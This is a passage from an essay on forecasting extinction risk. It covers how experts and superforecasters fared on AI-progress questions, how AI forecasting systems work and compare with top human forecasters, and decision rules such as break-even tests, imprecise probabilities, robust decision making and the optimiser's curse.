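| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
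| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasting error in the first row is smaller than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the median expert had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. But a reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. The four leading models had each solved one, three different problems in all, so only two of the new model's five correct answers were to problems that none of them had solved. Still, the new model reached that score within a few weeks, when the experts had expected it to take five years.

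The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of these seven. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The median LEAP expert did better, giving a 60% chance by 2040 and, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), 20% by 2030. One surprise doesn't refute a 20% forecast, since events given that probability should happen one time in five. The survey's median is much harder to excuse, because it was 28 years too late for an event less than two years away.

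Some people expected rapid progress and came closer. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, described an unusually fast path to superhuman AI. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace. The scenario underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. The scenario represented its authors' single most likely path, which was earlier than their median dates, so they should have expected roughly this somewhat slower pace.

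LEAP's panelists have revised their views in response to the surprises. The eighth round, in April and May 2026, repeated a first-round question that asked them to rate AI's importance as a technology by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between them. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts, although superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts in the XPT.

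### Luck, base rates or the choice of questions

These misses have several possible explanations, and they lead to different corrections.

Forecasters may have been unlucky, because the questions were closely connected and one surprise could affect several answers. If we treat each group in the XPT as one forecaster and the four AI questions as independent, the experts gave the actual results a probability 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65, times as high as the superforecasters did. That would be strong evidence that experts understand AI better. But all four results depended on how quickly language models improved. If there was only one surprise, the evidence is closer to that of a single question, which favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. The same applies to the later table, where one better model can improve several rows at once.

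Repeated misses are harder to attribute to luck. LEAP began three years after the XPT, when panelists already knew that AI had advanced faster than earlier forecasts had predicted, yet many still underestimated its pace. In the eighth round, the median panelist expected the longest task AI could complete to roughly double from 1.5 hours by the end of 2026. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

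The second explanation is that the forecasters relied on past rates of change that no longer applied. Sempere had warned that people who practise on short-range questions learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, and that this lesson could mislead them later. Todd's account of his own errors fits this explanation. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or fall back to the earlier rate. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two rates, but progress continued at the faster one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. After a score rises from 2% to 4%, it may be better to expect another doubling than another rise of two percentage points.

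This seems the best explanation for most of the AI errors, but it isn't an argument against extrapolation. The trend rule did at least as well as people in the XPT, and the AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. A forecaster who extended the recent trend would have done better than one who assumed a return to normal. But it is hard to know in advance which trend to extend, and the forecasters who expected rapid progress in green technology extended the wrong one.

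Judging only the questions that have already been settled also makes forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they were. Suppose people predict when AI will reach various scores, and their forecasts are unbiased, with half the scores reached earlier than predicted and half later. Someone who checks halfway through will see mostly the scores that were reached early and conclude that nearly everyone was too pessimistic. Todd wrote before the end of 2026, when some forecasts that may prove too high were still open, including his own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year.

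The AI Digest survey largely avoids this problem because its questions covered a fixed period that had ended. Its results are more mixed. Forecasters overestimated one benchmark score, clearly underestimated two and got two almost right. Revenue was still nearly twice the median forecast, so the early arrivals can't be the whole explanation. Benchmarks and revenue are only part of what matters. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

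### What this allows us to say about extinction

The AI results give us good reason to move older forecasts of AI capabilities to earlier dates, but much less reason to change an estimate of extinction by 2100. In the follow-up to the XPT, the skeptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by then. Even if all the risk they estimated depended on this happening, raising the 90% to 100% would increase their median estimate of existential catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. They differed from the concerned group mainly in what they expected capable AI to do, and no question scored so far tests that directly.

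The record weakens one of the skeptics' reasons, their assumption that the world changes slowly. Someone who has repeatedly been surprised by the speed of AI should be less confident in a forecast as late as 2450 for when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. But the lack of large economic effects somewhat supports the skeptics' view that new abilities take a long time to change society.

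Accuracy about the near future has also not correlated with any particular view of the distant future. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected this later. Together with the lack of correlation in the XPT, this is a reason not to settle the extinction debate by deferring to the forecasters with the best scores.

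Even the eventual outcome would hardly settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts in the XPT. Their median probabilities of human extinction by 2100 were 1% and 6%, so survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate by only 99/94, or about 1.05 to 1. For extinction caused by engineered pathogens, the medians were 0.01% and 1%. If 1% were correct, it would take about 80 independent repetitions of the century to favour it over 0.01% at odds of 20 to 1.

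A track record is more useful for the parts of an estimate that resemble questions people have already answered. The 25-year study gives us some reason to trust specialists about which countries will acquire nuclear weapons, but hardly any to trust them about whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. Someone using a chain of probabilities can therefore take the early probabilities from forecasters with good records, but should give those records much less weight at the last step, which nobody has a record of predicting.

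The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Once the group resolves, the institute will be able to check whether people who are accurate over five to eight years hold different views on extinction from those who are not, which would be better evidence than the short-range scores.

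## Using AI systems as forecasters

Hiring superforecasters for a single problem takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). AI systems now do about as well on many short-range questions for a dollar or two each. It is much less clear how reliable their answers are on questions about the distant future.

### How an AI forecasting system works

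Most systems consist of a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a scaffold, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes as a program that leads the model through a long research process. Suppose the question is whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026, as Metaculus asked in one tournament. A typical system works in five steps:

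1. **Decomposition.** The model splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the company has hired banks and how long such filings usually take.
2. **Search.** It looks for news and data on each part and discards pages that are old or irrelevant.
3. **Independent runs.** Several models, or one model several times, each give a probability without seeing the other answers.
4. **Aggregation.** The program takes the median, or another model reads all the reasoning and gives a final figure.
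5. **Recalibration.** The program corrects for biases in the system's earlier forecasts.

The usual method of recalibration is Platt scaling:

new odds = c × (old odds)^a

The developer chooses a and c to fit past results. If events that a system gave an 80% chance happened 90% of the time, and events it gave a 20% chance happened 10% of the time, then c is 1 and a is about 1.6. A review by Metaculus (2026) found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016, a small but reliable gain. Many successful developers also cap their forecasts, for example at 1% and 99%, so that one misreading cannot ruin their score for a whole season.

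When a is above 1, Platt scaling is a form of extremising and carries the same danger for very small probabilities. The correction above would turn 1 in 1,000 into about 1 in 57,000. A floor of 1% would raise both figures to 1 in 100.

Scaffolds make bots much better at forecasting. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat a plain version of the same model by a margin that Metaculus equates with about nine months of model progress. Combining forecasts from more bots helps only up to a point, because weak bots make the combined forecast less accurate.

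### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters, has 500 questions per round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgment about one-off events.

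In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The comparison uses fairly little human data. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions count towards the score. Cassi's entry dates from 10 May 2026, so none of its forecasts scored by the time of the announcement could have covered more than about ten weeks.

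Metaculus runs a separate contest between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters, or Pros, whom it selects for their records. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ Pros' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table uses each average score to show how much more probability the Pros typically gave to the actual outcome.

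| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Pros' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer gap was far from statistically significant. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individual Pros still took the top four places, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

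Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) covers the spring tournament. The Pro and bot teams forecast the same 99 questions, all about events due between January and May. Of these questions, 63 were yes-or-no, 27 were numeric and 9 were multiple choice. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros might have been clearly better or the bots slightly better.

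Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to the public. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a bot from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring cup. The summer cup was still running on 20 August, when bots held first place and five of the top ten places. He compares these results to exhibition matches. A season has only about fifty questions, according to Alexander, so luck plays a large part.

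### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected within days of the ForecastBench announcement. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the institute compared improving machines with a human baseline from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. Some of the market questions were similar to dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

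The institute had already acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results are a better reply, because they come from people forecasting the same questions at the same time and talking to each other. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's earlier tournaments, which the Pros had won by a large margin, but it wrote before Metaculus published the much closer spring and summer results. Neither contest tests how well people revise a forecast over several months, so that part of the objection stands.

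Another objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. For each market question, the institute gives entrants the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus tested 527 entrants against that price and found that 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted it unchanged. After a correction for running so many tests, none did demonstrably better. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did. Dominus gives these two results some weight because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. That is a weak reason to trust Cassi's result, because the institute had singled out the system for ranking high on the same questions.

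The human forecasters also saw the market price, and matching a good market is useful where one exists. But there is no liquid market on human extinction, so the systems' performance without a market price matters. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own plain models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models had no access to news, so their scores are weak evidence of how a full system with search would perform.

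The Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of American interest rate decisions with the market's. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but did not beat it and, by its own explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. However, the founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A system that only copied market prices could not have done that, but people whose systems lost money have less reason to report their results.

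### Leakage in tests on past events

Backtesting, or testing a system on questions that have already resolved, gives developers quick results, but information about the outcome can reach the system, a problem called leakage. The model may have seen the answer in training, or a search engine may return a page edited after the event. Telling a model to disregard the outcome does not work well. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to disregard the outcome and models that had not been exposed to it.

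Even a little leakage can matter when the margin is small. In one backtest, AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better), and its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If leaks affected the same share of questions and the system scored perfectly on those, its score would improve by about 0.0018, more than half of its lead. The share of affected questions could well be higher, because each question involves many search results.

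Backtests are still useful for development. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that the company did most of its work on resolved questions but treats live tournaments as the definitive test. Its bot ranked first of 163 in Metaculus's summer tournament at the time of writing. This division is sensible, but live tournaments can't currently test forecasts about the year 2100.

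### Conditional and causal forecasts

Long-run reasoning depends heavily on conditional forecasts, such as the risk from AI if governments sign a treaty. About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but expected them to improve gradually.

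Conditional forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. The institute's researchers therefore use simulations, including Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. For *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), Lee, Merrill and colleagues played eight games, each with five computer-controlled civilisations, and paused them at turn 60. They continued each game 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a civilisation lost its capital in 300 of 1,000 continuations, the true probability of that loss was 30%.

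The researchers gave 24 language models a report on the game at turn 60 and asked for probabilities, then revealed a fact about what happened later and asked again. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. But the size of the change was wrong, and on average their accuracy hardly improved. Their final errors were equivalent to missing the true probability by about 34 percentage points on every question. A rule that ignored the new fact and used averages from the other games would have missed by about 25 points.

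This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, which had not seen the other games. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning settings available and no forecasting scaffolds, so a specialised system might do better. The results still show that a model can correctly identify whether a piece of evidence makes an outcome more or less likely while misjudging how much.

A simulation can also test causal forecasts. In an earlier paper, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) proposed pairs of Freeciv games that are identical except for one deliberate change. The later study tested such changes in a disease simulator, where a vaccine reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population on day 21. All 23 models with complete answers beat a rule that ignored the vaccine. Without a vaccine, however, only 7 of 24 beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations. Vaccines are an easy case because scientists already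 know how they affect an epidemic, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of what an AI treaty would do.

### Rare events and explosive growth

Lee and colleagues tested AI models' forecasts of rare events in Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game *SimCity*. On 940 questions about events with a true probability of 5% or less, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models overestimated by less.

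Some overestimation was inevitable, because the researchers picked the questions because their true probabilities were low, and even a sensible forecaster with incomplete information will look too high on such a selection. But this effect alone cannot explain an average as high as 30%. The test also cannot measure the probabilities that matter most for extinction, since 1,000 replays are too few to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000.

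It is unclear whether better models will fix the problems with long-range forecasts. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) studied quantities that grow explosively and may then collapse, such as epidemics and hyperinflation. At long ranges, more capable models gave worse forecasts, mainly because they extended the growth too confidently. One model's forecast of Brazilian prices mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its median was about seven million times too high. When growth was steady, more capable models did better, even when a crash followed.

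In the later Freeciv study, by contrast, more capable models did better however far ahead they forecast, and the models' high estimates tended to be too low. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the values that models gave them only a 25% chance of exceeding about 56% of the time. The two studies used different questions, which may explain the conflict. Both found serious errors in the range of outcomes that the models considered plausible, and a single yes-or-no score can hide such errors.

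### Forecasts of AI progress

Like people, AI systems have underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Alexander. AI solved one in September.

One possible cause is that Metaculus instructs its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This works for most tournament questions but is bad advice for a field that is changing quickly. Systems that search for expert opinion will also find many human forecasts that underestimated the pace of change. Developers could change the instructions, but they would need evidence about when to expect rapid change, which a good score on ordinary questions does not provide.

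### What to use them for now

The best-supported use of AI forecasters is to answer far more short-range questions than people have time for. The top 15 prize-winning bots of autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 per question to run. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts and reasoning from three AI systems beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, so readers can see where they differ. Someone estimating a long-run risk could use such systems to forecast the early steps in a chain of events, or whether each of hundreds of possible warning signs will appear within a year.

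AI systems also make it easy to check whether conditional and overall forecasts are consistent. A researcher can ask for each probability in a separate run and use ordinary software to do the arithmetic. Inconsistent forecasts must include at least one mistake, although consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. De Neufville notes that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, so their forecasts are worth checking as well as people's.

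The third use is to explore many conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, more than any human panel would work through. An AI system could forecast all of them for about $1,400, at $1.40 each. Given the Freeciv results, the individual forecasts deserve little trust, but they could show which conditions seem to matter most, and people could then study those few carefully.

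Nobody has shown that AI systems can estimate the chance of extinction, the effects of a policy over several decades, or any probability far below 1 in 1,000. Agreement among several systems would add little evidence, because they are trained on much the same text and search the same web. Lee and colleagues also found that the size of the bias on rare events depended on how they asked for the forecasts. Anyone who publishes an AI estimate of a long-run risk should therefore ask the question in several forms and report how much the answers differ.

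## Acting on an uncertain estimate

A decision often requires less precision than a forecast. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 100. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%, so a buyer who trusts a range of 2% to 20% doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, the measure may or may not be worth buying, and the buyer needs some way to choose without a settled probability.

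### The break-even test

The general form of the test allows for measures that only partly work:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss × share of the risk that the measure removes)

If the measure removes only a tenth of the risk, its break-even point rises from 1% to 10%. That falls within the range of 2% to 20%, so the range no longer settles the choice. Two people can therefore agree about the size of a danger and still disagree about a treaty or a vaccine programme, because they expect it to reduce the danger by different amounts. Harmful side effects add to the cost. A measure with a 0.5% chance of causing another loss of 100 costs 1.5 rather than 1, so its break-even point is 1.5% even if it removes all of the original risk.

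Research may be worth paying for when the break-even probability falls inside the range of estimates. Suppose a measure that costs 1 would prevent a loss of 100, and the chance of that loss is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. If a study first reveals which figure is right, the buyer can skip the measure when the chance is 0.1%. This lowers the average cost, including expected losses, from 1 to 0.55, so the study is worth up to 0.45. No study could reveal the chance of human extinction so exactly, and some decisions can't wait for one.

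Passing the test doesn't make a policy legitimate, since Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restricting people's freedom based on disputed probabilities still applies.

### The case for a range

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares an imprecise probability, or range of probabilities, to a committee in a person's head. Each member has a precise probability that fits the evidence and updates it by Bayes' rule, and the person believes only what all the members agree on.

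The main argument for ranges is that evidence can be too weak to justify a single number. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give 50% to heads. Someone who knows nothing about a possibly biased coin might also say 50%, because they have no reason to favour either side, but only the first person has evidence for that number. A range can show this difference, with exactly 50% for the first coin and the full range from 0 to 100% for the second.

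Defenders of single numbers reply that they can show this difference too, because one more toss would hardly change the first person's credence but could change the second person's a lot. This works as a description of beliefs, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the coin they know, which makes no sense if 50% is all that matters.

A famous version of this preference uses an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think blue is less likely than red. Yet they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a range for blue of 0 to two-thirds, combined with a dislike of unknown odds, can explain them. Critics suspect a simpler cause, that people offered a strange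 bet assume the other side knows something they don't.

Precise inputs can also produce a range. Suppose two safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and nobody knows how the failures are connected. The chance that both fail could be anything from 0 to 10%. An engineer who reports 1% has assumed that the failures are independent, and reporting the range avoids that assumption.

### Choosing with a range

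If the estimate is a single probability, the standard advice is to choose the option with the best expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. If it is a range, an option can be best at one end and worst at the other, and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing. The table applies four of them to the measure that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, using a probability range of 0.1% to 10%.

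| Rule | Which options are acceptable | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any option, unless a single rival is better at every probability in the range | Buy or don't buy |
| Liberal rule | Any option that is best at some probability in the range | Buy or don't buy |
| Worst-case rule | The option whose lowest expected value is highest | Buy |
| Midpoint rule | The option that is best at the middle of the range | Buy |

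Maximality and the liberal rule can give different results when there are three options. Suppose a half-measure costs 0.6 and removes half of the risk. Doing nothing is best below a probability of 1%, and buying the full measure is best above 1%, so the half-measure is never best and the liberal rule excludes it. Maximality allows it because it is better than the full measure when the risk is low and better than doing nothing when the risk is high.

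The worst-case rule gives a clear answer by treating the most alarming probability as the true one. It would approve the measure at any price up to 10, even if nearly all the evidence supported the bottom of the range. The problem with the midpoint rule is that its answer depends on the choice of average. The ordinary midpoint favours buying, but the geometric mean is exactly the break-even point.

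### The case against a range

The best-known objection comes from *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010). Suppose somebody offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other, and you know about both in advance. With bet A, you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. With bet B, you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather.

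If you have a single probability for rain, you will always take at least one of the bets, because A is worth taking if the probability is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But suppose your probability is a range from 10% to 80%. Each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so under maximality or the liberal rule you may refuse A and, a moment later, refuse B. If you refuse both, you give up a certain $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do this, and concludes that rational people must have precise probabilities.

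The midpoint rule would prevent the mistake, but Elga argues that it makes the range pointless. With a range of 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45. Evidence too thin to justify a probability of 45% seems too thin to justify that price.

The worst-case rule also prevents the mistake, as Chandler and others pointed out and Elga accepted in a published correction. A person who follows the rule and thinks ahead can see that if they take A, they will want B as well, since the two together guarantee $5, but if they refuse A, they will also refuse B. So they take A. In some other situations, however, the rule leads people to pay to avoid free information.

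In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend the more permissive rules and argue that Elga's standard of rationality is too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the same problem arises outside probability. Anyone who cannot rank two goods, such as a career in music and one in medicine, can make a series of reasonable choices that together turn out worse than another series. Few people would conclude from this that everyone must be able to rank all goods precisely.

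Ranges of probabilities also make it harder to learn from evidence. If evidence is five times as likely when a danger is real as when it is not, Bayes' rule turns a range of 0.1% to 10% into one of about 0.5% to 36%, which is wider in percentage points even though the person has learned something. A range of 0 to 100% never narrows, because evidence of this kind cannot move a probability of exactly 0 or 100%, and the probabilities in between still fill the whole range after updating. People who use ranges therefore have to leave out the most extreme probabilities, and where they draw the line is also a judgment.

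A range seems a more honest description of the evidence about extinction than a single probability, but Elga's bets illustrate a risk in using one. A government that evaluates safety measures one at a time, rejecting each because its value is unclear, can miss a combination that is clearly worth having. It can avoid this by considering related measures together.

### When the range includes everything

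Some uncertainty seems too deep for even a range to help. An action has effects long after the point where anyone can foresee them, and these later effects may add up to far more than the ones people had in mind. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of this problem from a more serious one.

The harmless form affects every trivial act. Helping an old lady across the road delays her and other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. A descendant of one of those children might become a dictator. We can't assume that such effects fade or cancel out. If 100 effects of equal size are each good or bad at random, their total is typically about eight times the size of one effect, and for 10,000 effects it is about eighty times. But the effects do cancel exactly in expected value, because for every story in which helping produces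 a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The foreseeable good of helping her is therefore enough reason to do it.

In the serious form, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, both sides have real arguments and we have no obvious way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or it may reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population may strain the environment or produce more inventions. These arguments do not mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do, so we have no reason to think they cancel out. The combined indirect effects could be good or bad, and larger than the benefit to the children.

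In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) compares a bednet charity, which could save a young child's life for roughly $4,500, with a foundation that spends about $7,500 on granting a wish to a seriously ill child. Saving a life looks far better. But bednets could also slightly change the environment, economic growth and the pace of invention, and through them the risk of human extinction. If the future could contain enormous numbers of people, even a tiny change in that risk outweighs the lives saved directly, and nobody knows whether bednets would raise or lower it.

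Mogensen argues that the range of reasonable probabilities is therefore wide enough to include some that favour the wish. Under the maximality rule, a person who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets. The same doubt applies to projects meant to reduce the risk of extinction, since there is little evidence that they work. He admits that he can't prove the range is that wide, and he is inclined to think the usual rankings of charities are right. But he has no good theory of decision-making that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

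One critic, Gregory Lewis, argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that if an hour's or a week's thought would change a credence, that is a reason to do more research. He thinks people who try to do good have spent too much effort on easy questions that matter less. The advice is sensible, but he expects such research to reduce his uncertainty only a little. More research could keep moving the estimate without settling it, as on Bostrom's deliberation ladder.

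Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, look for a solution in how people decide. A person can follow a reasonable procedure, such as a simple rule of thumb, without knowing which option would turn out best. Simon Friederich distinguishes between sensitive and insensitive causes to clarify which cases are truly complex. A cause is insensitive if it would have the same effect in many different circumstances. For example, a bednet would stop mosquitoes in most circumstances, but its effect on politics a century later would depend on a great many other events.

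Greaves herself raises the most important doubt, which is that most people decide whether to take a degree, have a child or go to war without being paralysed, even though nobody knows how to weigh the arguments involved. Either donors should be equally relaxed, or something else explains their discomfort. Cluelessness seriously weakens any claim to know which action is best for the whole of the future, but it is a much weaker objection to a measure that people can justify by its effects over the next few decades.

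### Robust decision making

In 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands after Argentina occupied them, sceptics at RAND challenged its combat modellers to predict the outcome of the war. The modellers declined, saying that their models were for insight, not prediction, and the sceptics wondered what the insight was worth. RAND later answered by using models to find weaknesses in a plan. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the resulting method, robust decision making, as a way to make better decisions without better predictions.

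It works roughly as follows:

1. The people affected by a decision list their goals, the available options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts simulate each option in hundreds or thousands of futures, using different assumptions and, where experts disagree, different models.
3. They search the results for the conditions under which each option fails, which makes the exercise a stress test.
4. They add or change options to deal with those failures. The new options are often adaptive plans, which combine early steps with warning signs to watch for and responses prepared in advance.
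5. Everyone compares the advantages and drawbacks of the options, and the process starts again if none is good enough.

An early study compared four options: carbon taxes, subsidies for low-emission technology, both together, and neither. Its model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the analysts chose 1,611 combinations of values for them. All of these reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000, but the emissions they projected for the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten. No single forecast would have been credible, but using taxes and subsidies together performed well across the whole set.

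Analysts often compare options by their regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option for the same future. In the invented example below, each cell gives the total cost of a policy, including damage, with the regret in brackets.

| Policy | Small danger | Moderate danger | Severe danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 20 (5) | 100 (80) | 80 |
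| Full programme now | 15 (15) | 15 (0) | 20 (0) | 15 |
| Small programme, expanded if warning signs appear | 3 (3) | 18 (3) | 30 (10) | 10 |

The adaptive plan is never the cheapest, but its largest regret is smaller than any other plan's. Someone who wants to avoid a decision that looks terrible afterwards would choose it, apparently without using any probabilities.

But choosing which futures to include as columns still requires a judgment about probability. Suppose we add a future in which the danger is severe and arrives without warning, so that the adaptive plan costs 90 while the other two policies cost the same as in the severe future. The adaptive plan's regret there is 70, and the full programme now has the lowest maximum regret. Leaving that future out means treating it as too unlikely to matter. Some analysts prefer to count the futures in which a policy does well, but this gives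 every simulated future equal weight, so the result depends on how many of each kind they include.

It is better to state the probabilities openly. If only the small and severe dangers are possible, the adaptive plan has the lowest expected cost when the chance of the severe one is between about 4% and 55%. This is the break-even test again, and it may settle an argument, because a person who puts that chance at 10% and another who puts it at 40% can support the same plan.

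Adaptive planning suits dangers that develop slowly and leave time to respond, such as rising seas. It works less well for extinction, which may come without the warning signs an adaptive plan depends on, and after which no one could correct the plan. It can still help with the earlier stages of a danger, when there is something to observe.

### The optimiser's curse

People who compare many options and choose the one with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because the option chosen is the one with the most favourable error.

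The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, then:

corrected value = prior mean + (prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)) × (measured value − prior mean)

Suppose the true values of some kind of project average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and measurements of them have errors with a standard deviation of 3. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances of 1 and 9. The fraction of a measured value to keep is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of the two variances. Here it is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or a tenth, so a measured value of 10 should be read as 1. If a rival project measured only 3, but with an error standard deviation of 1, the fraction is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or a half. Its value should be read as 1.5, which ranks it above the first project.

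This matters for long-run projects because their estimates tend to have the largest errors. A charity that claims to do a thousand times as much good as others by preventing extinction may well be better than they are, but probably by much less than a thousand times. The same effect could exaggerate dangers. If a foundation estimates twenty risks and funds work on the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is probably too high.

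The correction is accurate only if the prior is. In the example, a measurement of 10 or more should occur only about once in 1,300 projects, so anyone who sees several should suspect that projects differ more than the prior assumed. If a few projects are hundreds of times better than the rest, a bell-curve prior will wrongly shrink the estimates for those projects. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports that a mistake in their simulation made some of the published figures for disappointment wrong, though their general conclusions held.

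### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky proposed and Bostrom developed, an unarmed stranger asks for your money and promises something fantastic in return. Suppose the stranger wants £10 and offers to save a quadrillion lives by magic. If you think the offer has a one in a trillion chance of being true, the expected benefit is a thousand lives, and handing over the money seems well worth it. If you assign a lower probability, the stranger can make up for it by promising to save more lives.

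A partial answer is to believe bigger promises less. If your credence halves each time the promise doubles, the stranger gains nothing by raising it. Tiny probabilities are also the least reliable, since errors in the argument behind them matter so much. But neither point shows that your credence must fall fast enough for every promise, and it is still unclear whether to follow expected value if it falls more slowly.

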